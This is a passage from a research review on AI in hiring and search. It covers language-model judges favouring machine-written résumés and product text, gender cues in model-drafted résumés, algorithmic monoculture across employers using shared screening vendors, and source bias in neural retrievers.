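For products, the models chose the machine-written text 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. People chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 36% of the time, while the five models chose them 77% to 95% of the time. The evidence for scientific papers was weaker. In the 2024 preprint, people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so Laurito and colleagues acknowledged that those abstracts might simply be better. The human judges in that version were a small group of research assistants.

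The design also lets researchers check whether each model preferred its own descriptions to those of the other four. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the published results from the public data and compared how often a model's text won when that model judged it and when another model did.

| | Text by the judge's own model won | Text by another model won |
|---|---|---|
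| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| Scientific papers | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% |

The combined advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could be zero. The method would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points, but it could easily miss one below 3. The film data were the noisiest and do not rule out a larger effect. For products, at least, the preference for machine-written text over human text was many times stronger than any preference for a model's own text.

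Żatuchin compares this with a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. Models favoured their own text by about 15 points, though with a very wide margin of error. A passage that a model writes to answer a question contains what that model already believes, so the model may favour the passage because of that belief. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the human and machine descriptions covered the same facts, which left style as the main difference.

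This may also explain why Awuni and colleagues found a family advantage when Żatuchin found no clear advantage even for a model's own text. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' study compared open-ended replies, which can differ in content as well as style. Both 2026 papers use models from 2024 or earlier, so the strength of either preference in current models is unknown.

If models from different companies share a preference for AI-written text, replacing the judge with a rival company's model won't remove it. A seller who has GPT-4 write a product description has an advantage over one who writes without help, whichever of the five tested models is the judge.

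## Résumés written by one model and screened by another

A job applicant whose résumé goes to a screening model may be in much the same position as that seller. Xu and colleagues tested this with 2,245 résumés that job seekers wrote before language models were widely used. The experiment changed only the summary at the top. Nine models each read a résumé without its summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's, shown in random order.

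The judge received only the two summaries, without the rest of the résumé or a job advertisement. The prompt presented them as two candidates, and the judge had to choose which had the stronger résumé.

### What a bias of 82% means

Xu and colleagues define the bias as a difference between two selection rates:

bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own text − share in which it picks the other text

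The two shares add up to 100%, so a bias of 82% means the judge picks its own summary in 91 pairs out of 100 and the applicant's in 9. The paper describes such differences as a percentage "more likely", which understates them, since 91 is about ten times 9.

Eight of the nine models had a bias of between 26% and 98% before any adjustment for quality. The smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, had none. Xu and colleagues then used a regression to estimate what each judge would do if the two summaries matched in length, tone, types of words and similarity to the rest of the résumé. They also repeated the experiment with models told to polish the applicant's own summary without adding or removing facts. The last column below is calculated from the regression coefficients for this second experiment.

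| Judge | Bias when it wrote a new summary | Bias when it polished the applicant's summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1% | −6% |

The polished version is the fairer test, because a model that writes a new summary can draw on the whole résumé and include useful facts the applicant may have left out of their own summary. In one example from the paper, the applicant's summary mentions a friendly attitude and a talent for network problems, while GPT-4o's adds a university degree, fluency in Twi and several past jobs. A screener who saw only those two summaries would have good reason to choose GPT-4o's. Polishing removes most of this advantage, but it also reduces the difference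 in style, so either change could explain the drop in GPT-4o's bias.

Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to choose the better summary in 30 pairs each, without telling them who had written which. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when people preferred the applicant's. Some of this disagreement may arise because the tasks differed. People were asked which summary represented the full résumé more effectively, and they could open the résumé, while the models had to pick the stronger candidate from the summaries alone.

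Comparing two versions of the same person's résumé also measures how consistent a judge's preference is, which can be very different from how strong it is. If a judge always scored its own text a tenth of a point higher on a 100-point scale, that text would win every pair and the bias would be 100%, but the difference would change a real shortlist only when two applicants were almost tied.

### Ten résumés for four places

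To estimate the effect on a shortlist, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds in each. Each round had five applicants, whose résumés appeared twice, once with the human-written summary and once with a summary written by the judge. The judge had to pick four of the ten résumés. An unbiased judge would pick two of each kind on average, or 40% of each.

On average across three judges, the machine-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in those such as agriculture and the automobile trade. If these figures are relative increases, the machine-written versions had about a 44% chance and the others 36% at the low end, and about 49% and 31% at the high end. If "more likely" again means a difference in percentage points, the chances range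 from about 52% and 29% to 70% and 10%.

On either reading the advantage is substantial, but with only four places, one applicant's gain is another's loss. If all ten résumés had machine-written summaries, each would again have a 40% chance of selection on average. If only one applicant did without, that applicant would face nine rivals with the advantage instead of five.

### When both summaries come from models

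These results don't show whether the judges prefer their own text or machine-written text in general. Xu and colleagues had three judges compare their own summaries with each other's, but they didn't have any judge compare human summaries with another model's.

GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summaries over its own about 70% of the time. DeepSeek chose its own over GPT-4o's 64% of the time, so GPT-4o favored DeepSeek's writing at least as much as DeepSeek did. Llama chose its own summaries about half the time against either model's. With controls for quality, DeepSeek's bias toward its own summaries was 12% against GPT-4o and 15.5% against Llama, equivalent to choosing its own in about 56 and 58 of 100 pairs, respectively. GPT-4o still preferred DeepSeek's summaries, and Llama had no clear preference.

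The pattern was different for the polished summaries. Llama had a 33% bias toward its own text over GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o favored both rivals' versions over its own. Based on the human ratings, Llama's bias against GPT-4o was 13%, but the 95% interval, from −22% to 47%, was too wide to show whether Llama favored its own text.

A test of newer models also found that the direction varies, but it deserves little weight because it comes from a company that offers a résumé-screening tool. i10X (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended hiring 84% of candidates with résumés it had written and 42% of those with résumés by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also rated its own résumés lower, by 15 points, so those résumés may have been worse. Résumés by Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an average hire rate of 94.5% across the four judges. Claude must have recommended at least 78% of those candidates, even if the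 other three judges recommended all of them, and that is close to its rate for its own résumés.

### Could one style take over?

Xu and colleagues warn of a "lock-in" effect. If most employers screen with one model and that model favors its own style, applicants have a reason to write with it too. Over repeated rounds of hiring, its style could become the norm, and people who use another tool or none would be at a greater disadvantage. The paper's simulation covers only one round, so it does not test this.

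Applicants would be locked in to one company's model only if screening models clearly favored their own text over a rival's, and the evidence for that is mixed. A general drift toward résumés in a machine-written style seems more likely, because an applicant could benefit from using almost any capable model without knowing which one the employer uses.

Recruiters already describe something like this drift. In The Business Times' *Picture-perfect AI resumes push firms back to tests, referrals*, a managing director at a London agency says that candidates' formatting can look oddly uniform and that phrases such as "proven track record" recur. AmplifyME, which sells candidate assessments, found that about 84% of applicants for early-career finance jobs use AI tools to prepare applications or interview answers.

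Some employers reject a résumé because it looks machine-written, so a style that helps with a screening model may hurt with the person who reads it next. And once most applicants write in the same way, employers learn little from the writing. Recruiters say employers are turning to live tests and personal recommendations instead. Recommendations favor people who already know someone at the company, so using them to avoid the screening model's bias could be unfair in another way.

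### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the bias. First, they instructed the judge to assess only the quality of the content, and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. Second, they took a majority vote among the original judge and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little self-preference.

| Remaining bias | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
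|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to judge content only | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The instruction is easy to add, but it worked well only for Llama. GPT-4o and DeepSeek still chose their own summaries in about 80 pairs out of 100. The voting panel still chose the machine-written summary 62 to 65 times out of 100.

Adding two voters that choose at random would have achieved most of the vote's reduction in bias. Random voters disagree with each other half the time, which leaves the decision to the original judge. The other half of the time they agree and decide the result, favoring each summary equally often. This halves any bias, so GPT-4o's would fall from 82% to 41%. The smaller of the two models may choose almost at random, since the regression explained almost none of its choices between its own summaries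 and human ones.

Random votes would also halve a judge's preference for a résumé that really is better. An employer needs to know whether the panel still recognizes good applicants, but Xu and colleagues measured only the bias. A fairer trial would include pairs of résumés with a known difference in qualifications and check how often the panel picks the more qualified applicant.

### Gender from the first model to the second

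A model that drafts a résumé can also reveal information the applicant never meant to share. Researchers in Italy and France studied this in a paper published in PNAS in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), they had six models generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The prompts assigned each imaginary applicant's gender at random, so any consistent difference between men's and women's résumés came from the models.

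After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81% of the time, so deleting the name from such a résumé would not make it anonymous. According to El Comercio's *La IA refleja estereotipos de género al hacer currículos*, women's résumés had 31.1% more terms for language skills, 10% more for an agreeable personality and 6.5% more for tasks that don't lead to promotion, but 5.1% fewer terms associated with ambitious positions.

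In the screening stage, the average gap between men's and women's scores was close to zero, but women scored lower in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones. If women scored four points lower than men in half of the occupations and four points higher in the other half, the average gap would be zero. A woman applying to be a carpenter would still be at a four-point disadvantage, as would a man applying to be a nurse. An audit that reported only the average would pass this screening model, even though it favors applicants whose gender already dominates the occupation.

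The models' pay recommendations followed real gender gaps by occupation when the application stated the applicant's gender. The effect was weaker when only a name suggested it, and it varied by model. A classifier can detect gender in a résumé's wording, but that signal is fainter still, so a screening model may not act on it.

If the screening model does act on the signal, then both models associate certain jobs with men and others with women, in addition to favoring similar prose. The applicant's tool supplies the cue that the employer's tool responds to. Real applicants give the drafting model their own history and can edit the draft, so they can remove such cues if they notice them.

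### Evidence from employers

Three in ten UK employers are bringing AI into recruitment, according to Coffey's *Hired by a robot*, but experiments with real employers are scarce. The most detailed case is in Clark's (2026) column about the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, *What if the HR department's AI prefers resumes written by AI?* The firm advertised a technical job in its human resources department and received 178 applications, when a year earlier such a post would have drawn about twenty. The department set up an agent in Microsoft Copilot, gave it the job's requirements and had it pick the best candidates, while staff drew up their own shortlist of about a dozen.

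The lists did not match. Clark reports that the agent favored polished résumés in which people with limited experience or marginal roles claimed exceptional technical achievements in record time or parts in huge projects. AI had clearly helped write these résumés. The firm's head of human resources offered several explanations. AI tools make it easy to match a résumé to the advertised requirements. Familiarity with AI was one of those requirements, so the agent may have treated signs of AI use as evidence of skill. Or it may have preferred the résumés because AI had helped write them.

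One vacancy isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the staff's list isn't necessarily correct. Still, the exaggerated claims resemble the overstated experience in the hospital records clerk's invented résumé. The person hired was on the staff's list and was not the agent's first choice.

Human employers also favor applicants who get help with their writing. CIPD's *Algorithmic writing assistance on résumés increases hires* reports a field experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton on an online labor market, in which applicants who received algorithmic writing assistance were hired 8% more often. The study found no evidence that the assistance deceived employers into hiring less qualified people. Some of a screening model's preference for polished text may therefore be reasonable, because clear writing makes a candidate's strengths easier to see.

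The effects that Xu and colleagues measured could be smaller in practice. A real screening model usually reads the whole résumé alongside a job description, and differences in experience should often outweigh the style of one paragraph. Many applicants also edit what a model writes for them, and all nine models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. But the experiment kept work history and skills identical in both versions. If an applicant's tool also inflates the work history, as seems to have happened in some of the résumés at Addleshaw Goddard, a screening model that accepts the claims without checking them could give the applicant a larger advantage than style alone would.

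## Many employers using the same screening model

An applicant rejected by one employer's screening model can apply to another employer. If both employers use the same model, the second application may do little more than repeat the first. This matters to employers too, because each chooses from the people the others didn't hire.

### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own reviewer or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either reviewer, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the reviewers err independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

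Suppose the applicants are Ana and Ben, who would both do the job well, and Carl, who would not. The algorithm ranks them Ana, Carl, Ben. The firm that hires first gets Ana, so the algorithm's mistake doesn't harm it. If the other firm uses the same ranking, it gets Carl, whereas its own reviewer might have ranked Ben above him.

Whether that extra chance makes up for the reviewer's lower accuracy depends on the error rates. In this invented case, reviewers rank Carl first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The algorithm ranks him first only 5% of the time, second 50% and last 45%. Ana and Ben are equally likely to come out ahead of each other. A firm's chance of hiring Carl is then:

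| | Rival uses its own reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewer | 26% | 29% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 14.5% | 27.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. One of them then hires Carl whenever the shared ranking puts him in the top two, which happens 55% of the time, so each firm's chance of hiring him averages 27.5%. If both had kept their reviewers, the firm that goes first would hire him 20% of the time and the other would hire him in 40% of the remaining cases. That totals 52%, or an average of 26% per firm.

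Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of reviewer accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must be better on average than the next candidate in that ranking. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival used a less accurate ranking.

The losses in their examples are small. With three applicants and normally distributed errors, the shared algorithm can lower the total value of the hires by about 4%. With three firms and four applicants, each firm's result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. A much more accurate algorithm makes both firms better off. In Plackett-Luce, a standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. The proof therefore shows that a more accurate tool can make hiring worse overall, but not that it usually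 does.

### Who gains in a large market

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extended the analysis to many firms and let applicants choose among offers. Each applicant has a true value, but firms see only an estimate, which is the true value plus a random error. All firms see the same estimate if they share an algorithm; otherwise each has its own, with independent errors. Each firm makes offers to everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, set to fill its jobs, and applicants accept their favorite.

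When firms estimate an applicant's quality separately, the applicant needs only one estimate above the cutoff. A strong applicant who tries 25 firms will almost certainly get one, while a weak applicant would need extraordinary luck. Peng and Garg prove that, as the number of firms grows, the market hires only the best applicants, however noisy each firm's estimates are. A shared algorithm gives each applicant only one estimate, so adding firms doesn't correct its mistakes.

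The proof assumes that very large errors are very rare. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Peng and Garg later showed that if large errors are common enough, hiring with many firms becomes random instead. The proof also requires independent errors, and the overlap measured between language models suggests that real screening models would fall well short of the ideal.

Applicants do better on average with the shared algorithm. One of Peng and Garg's examples has 1,000 applicants, 25 firms and 500 jobs. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the estimates are pure noise. With a shared estimate, 500 people get offers from all 25 firms and take their favorite. With separate estimates, each firm makes offers to about 2.7% of applicants, and those who get any offer get 1.4 on average. The firms still fill all 500 jobs, but far fewer of the people hired get their first choice.

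Not everyone benefits from the shared algorithm. A strong applicant is almost sure to get a job somewhere when firms judge her separately, but if they all use the same algorithm, one bad estimate leaves her with none. She might prefer separate judgments even though the shared algorithm gives her a better chance at her favorite firm.

Sending more applications also helps less when firms share an algorithm. Extra applications then only widen the applicant's choice of employers, whereas with separate estimates each one is another chance to get over the cutoff. Peng and Garg see this as an advantage of a shared algorithm, because people who can afford many applications are often better off. They cite figures from the Common Application, a system for applying to US colleges, where students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

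### Simulated employers, real language models

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions with 20 language models, which rated 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. In their simulation, every firm was filling the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if firms had chosen applicants at random. That share was somewhat higher when all the models came from one company or when firms used only the newest model from each company, and much higher when every firm used the same model.

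With 60 applicants, 20 firms hold 300 interviews in total, whichever way they select people. If they select at random, almost everyone gets at least one interview, and the average is five. If they use the language models, about 12 people get none and the other 48 average just over six, because the models tend to pick the same people. Kim and colleagues accept that some of this concentration may be reasonable, because some résumés are poor fits. Firms filling different kinds of jobs would probably agree less.

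The researchers then simulated hiring with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each filling one job. As Peng and Garg predicted, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model.

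For employers, accuracy mattered more than variety. By the researchers' own ratings, the worst hires among the arrangements that used language models came from a single shared model chosen at random, and the best came from using the newest model from each AI company. Those newest models agreed with one another more than a random mix did, but they were also more accurate. An employer that picks a weaker model just to be different may therefore lose more than it gains.

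### Four million applications to one vendor

The best evidence from actual hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

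Applicants play 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications.

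Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as a rejection. They don't know what the employers decided, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read them all.

The researchers calculated the independence baseline by multiplying the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, then averaging the results over all applicants. Toups and colleagues used a simpler version of this baseline in 2023.

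The share of people who got no recommendation was above the baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, it was 10%, while a rough calculation assuming four independent decisions at the average rejection rate gives 3%. Among those who applied to ten, it was 4%, compared with about 0.02% by the same calculation. But 84% of people applied only once and 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people. The evidence for excess joint rejection is strong because it comes from the whole dataset, but the figure for ten applications is less precise.

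Different companies shared 42 of the models, so in a few cases the same model scored an applicant for two positions and gave the same score both times. More often, different models scored the same game results, which pymetrics kept and reused for 330 days. Someone who played badly because she was tired would carry those results into every application for almost eleven months. Training a separate model for each employer can't correct an error in data that all the models use.

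Another possible cause is that rejected applicants keep applying, while those who find work stop. The people who apply ten times would then be unusually hard to place. The simulation avoids most of this problem because it starts from a random sample of 1,000 applicants. The researchers asked pymetrics to score these people with 495 of its models, and got results for 939. Each of the 939 received at least 52 recommendations, so none was rejected by every model.

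But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers drew each person's simulated applications from positions whose models had also scored applicants for jobs the person had actually applied for. Each person had to submit 25 applications for the share rejected everywhere to fall below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

The 0.1% threshold depends heavily on the few people whom most models reject, since 0.1% of 939 is about one person. If the applicant with only 52 recommendations applied to 25 of the 495 models at random, she would have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendations. Most applicants would need far fewer than 25 applications to get one, though a recommendation only puts them among the people a recruiter might consider.

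### How much the comparison proves

To see whether ordinary hiring shows the same pattern, Bommasani and colleagues turned to a 2022 study by Kline, Rose and Walters. In that correspondence study, the researchers sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies and recorded which ones led to a callback. Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés with the same name and other key characteristics as coming from one applicant. The share of these applicants with no callbacks was close to the independence baseline:

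| Applications sent | Number of applicants | Expected with no callback | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 405 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor. The employers in the correspondence study used a mix of people and algorithms, probably from several vendors.

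But the invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing, and real applicants differ in appeal. Eckhardt and Lee's result about hard inputs applies here, because some people are harder to place than others. Suppose half of all applicants have a 67% chance of rejection at any position, the other half have a 17% chance, and employers decide independently. The average rejection rate is then 42%, and 10% of people who apply to four positions are rejected by all of them. Both figures match those at pymetrics. These two groups alone would leave only about 1% of people with no recommendation after ten applications, but adding a small group whom almost every employer rejects could raise that to 4%.

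The contrast therefore can't show how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor and how much from differences between applicants. A fairer comparison would follow the same real people through employers that use different vendors.

The pymetrics data also can't show how many of the shared rejections were mistakes, because the researchers had no measure of job performance. Like Bone and colleagues' experiment with language models, the study measures consensus rather than shared errors. Its figures may not apply to résumé screening, because the pymetrics models scored games, not text.

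### Racial gaps that disappear in the average

Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, a hiring process raises concern about adverse impact if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. In an earlier analysis, pymetrics researchers pooled all applications and found no such gap. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the new data, then examined each position separately, as is done under the US guidelines.

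| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rate relative to white applicants, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

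(Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the university's summary, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants. In the paper, these are shares of applications.)

Pooling selection rates across jobs can hide gaps that run in opposite directions, as the average did in the study of gender in machine-written résumés. If a model favors Black applicants for one job and white applicants for another, the pooled rates can match even though the rates for each job fail the four-fifths rule.

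The position-level figures cover only positions where at least 30 applicants reported their race, and most applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups studied. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. It can also occur without a shared vendor, since 156 employers with separate tools might each have had gaps. But when employers share a vendor, related models can screen the same applicant repeatedly. The shared vendor also put all the records in one place, which made it possible to measure the gaps.

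### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan point out that sharing an algorithm changes who finds work, but not how many people do. If two firms share a ranking and hire one after the other, the runner-up at the first becomes the top candidate at the second. An applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because each hire leaves fewer competitors.

Kim and colleagues' simulations fit this argument. Thirty firms with one job each hire 30 of the 60 applicants whichever models they use, although the share of applicants who get an interview varies widely. The pymetrics data don't contradict it either, because other people may have filled the jobs that the rejected applicants wanted. Hedden and Raghavan note that some jobs may stay empty if firms with the same ranking all pursue the same few people, but they consider this a small caveat. None of these studies measures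 how often this happens in practice.

The total also doesn't measure how long one person stays out of work. It could stay the same each year while a shared model keeps rejecting the same people. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that sharing a model makes this more likely. They argue that a good algorithm would change its ranking in response to new qualifications and recent work.

Firms that use different algorithms can also reject the same person repeatedly. Suppose two firms each hire their top-ranked applicant. One ranks three applicants A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so they hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is out of work again.

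This shows that separate algorithms don't guarantee turnover, but the defense of shared algorithms depends on how often they update. The pymetrics models are a poor example of the responsive algorithm Hedden and Raghavan have in mind, because they reused the same game results for 330 days. Someone who completed a training course during that time would still have been judged on the old results.

Whether employers share one algorithm or use a mixture also affects whether whole groups are shut out. If every available algorithm is heavily biased against some group, a single shared one will shut out at least one group completely, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't shut out a whole group, but an unlucky mixture still could. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that neither arrangement is safer in general. They add that bias is easier to find and correct in a single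 algorithm, but someone has to look for it in the right way, as the pooled pymetrics audit shows.

### Human review and lotteries

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote both papers by Bommasani and colleagues, objects to exclusion at an earlier stage. As Hedden and Raghavan describe her unpublished argument, a person has a chance at a job only if a human will consider the application. When all employers use the same screening model, the same people miss that chance everywhere. Creel argues that these people could reasonably reject such a system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. She prefers an alternative in which each employer adds some randomness to its screening.

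Hedden and Raghavan reply that an applicant has a chance before the model scores the application, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can provide practice or encouragement, but they see little value in human review that doesn't lead to a job.

The sports comparison works best for a single application. When twenty employers share a model and its stored results, someone who applies to all of them is more like a team whose one season decides whether it makes the playoffs in twenty championships. The applicant has a chance at the start, but only one for all twenty applications.

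A lottery could spread human review widely while changing only a modest share of what each employer reads. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same 20 employers, and each employer has time to read 250 applications. If all of them use the same ranking and read the top quarter, no one reads the other 750. If each employer instead reads the top 200 and draws 50 at random from the remaining 800, only about 220 people go unread by all 20. Each employer then misses the applicants ranked 201 to 250 unless they are drawn.

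If the people reading applications always hire from the top 200, the lottery does little to change who gets a job, and Hedden and Raghavan's objection holds. But if the model has missed good applicants, some readers will find and hire them. The lottery would then give employers evidence about how people with low scores perform at work, which the pymetrics study lacked.

Another argument for lotteries is based on fairness. Hedden and Raghavan report that Jain, Creel and Wilson, in a 2024 paper, called for some randomness when organizations use machine learning to allocate scarce goods. That paper draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people with unequal claims should still get chances in proportion to their claims. Hedden and Raghavan doubt Broome's view and point out that even if he is right, a lottery can be less fair than no lottery. If two applicants deserve chances of 90%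 and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one is closer to the ideal than tossing a coin. This is a good reason not to toss a coin, but a weaker objection to a draw for a fifth of the reading places, where strong applicants keep most of their advantage.

### Lost information and the ensemble reply

Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously. When firms replace their own assessments with a shared one, the market loses whatever information about applicants the separate assessments would have revealed. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model and Peng and Garg's model both depend on this loss.

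They reply that a shared algorithm could use all of that information. An ensemble combines many assessments into one score, for example by averaging them. In their simulations, 1,000 applicants had true values with a standard deviation of 1, and each assessment added an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms made the best hires when they all used the ensemble, slightly worse hires when they used separate assessments, and worse still when they all used a single assessment. The ensemble did best because every hiring decision used all the information, whereas a firm deciding separately used only its own.

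The benefit is smaller if the assessments share errors. With the same spread of values and errors, the accuracy of a score can be expressed as its correlation with applicants' true values:

| Score used to rank applicants | Correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| One assessment | 0.89 |
| Average of 25, with independent errors | 0.995 |
| Average of 25, with errors correlated at 0.4 | 0.95 |

Shared errors therefore remove almost half the gain from averaging. Hedden and Raghavan point out that shared errors also weaken the case for keeping separate algorithms, because those algorithms would often make the same mistakes.

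An ensemble may also be hard to build. Competing employers would have to contribute assessments of the same people, and if those assessments come from hiring managers, the algorithm saves little work. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this problem. Averaging the 495 pymetrics models would be easier, but it couldn't correct for an applicant's bad day at the games, because all 495 models use the same results.

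A shared algorithm may also stop employers from discovering its mistakes, which Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling objection. Employers learn how well someone works only after hiring them. If the shared model underrates people who changed careers, for instance, few firms hire them, so employers get little evidence that the model was wrong. With separate models, it is more likely that at least one firm will hire them.

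Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring with 100 applicants. Firms that began with separate information about the applicants made better hires over time than firms that began with the same limited information. Firms that began by pooling all the separate information did best. But the simulation assumed that every firm learns how well every other firm's employees perform, which Hedden and Raghavan admit is unrealistic. Real employers would have much less evidence to help them correct a shared mistake.

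They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good people its rivals overlook. They cite a 2025 result by Kleinberg and colleagues showing that when firms freely choose between shared and independent rankings, the total value of the hires is at least half of the best possible. That bound still allows a large loss.

To find those overlooked people, an employer has to consider some applicants whom its model ranks low. It could use a lottery, or an exploring model that raises an applicant's score when the estimate is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues that tested an exploring model on interview and hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. It selected a more demographically diverse group than models that ranked applicants only by estimated quality, apparently because its estimates for minority applicants were less certain.

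## Search and recommendation systems that rank machine-written text

Search, like hiring, involves far more text than anyone can read, so a program decides what appears at the top. Laurito and colleagues found that language models often favor machine-written descriptions when choosing between two texts. Most search rankers instead score each page separately for how well it fits the query, so a preference for machine-written text has to enter through that score.

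### How a ranker orders pages

The older method counts words. BM25, a standard formula of this kind, gives a page a higher score if it contains the words in the query, especially rare ones. Many newer systems use a neural retriever, which tries to match meanings:

1. An encoder, usually a small language model, turns each page into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. The system does this in advance and stores the results.
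2. When someone enters a query, the encoder turns it into a vector of the same length.
3. The system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. A higher total means that the page is closer to the query.
4. The pages with the highest totals often go to a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the query and the page together and settles the final order.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, one for the topic and one for how smoothly the text reads. A query about pruning roses is (1, 0.2). A gardener's page is (0.8, 0.1), and a machine-written page with the same advice is (0.8, 0.5). The gardener's page scores 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 and the machine-written page scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.90, so the machine-written page ranks higher because it reads more smoothly. The numbers in a real vector have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

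The encoder learns from queries paired with relevant and irrelevant pages. Training moves each query's vector closer to the relevant page's vector and away from the others. If the relevant pages tend to read more smoothly, the encoder can improve its results by favoring smooth writing in general. A re-ranker trained on the same examples can learn the same shortcut.

### The first experiments

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023), Dai, Zhou and colleagues gave the preference its usual name, source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and about 110,000 Wikipedia passages, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. The researchers and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was machine-written, and judged the two equally relevant in at least 98% of cases.

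The table shows how often each version of a relevant abstract came first in the search results. For the remaining queries, the top result was irrelevant.

| Ranker | Human original first | Machine rewrite first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (counts words) | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE (neural) | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| TAS-B (neural) | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Contriever (neural) | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| monoT5 (re-ranker) | 19.7% | 39.7% |

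The re-ranker put the rewrite first twice as often as the original. BM25 tended to put the original first, perhaps because people wrote the queries and chose words closer to those in the originals. When ChatGPT wrote the abstracts instead, BM25 put each version first equally often.

The gap was smaller on a standard measure covering the top five results, where TAS-B scored 43.1 for the human-written originals and 47.5 for the rewrites. Many of the originals had probably dropped only a place or two, which matters most when a system uses only the first result.

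### Predictable text or biased examples?

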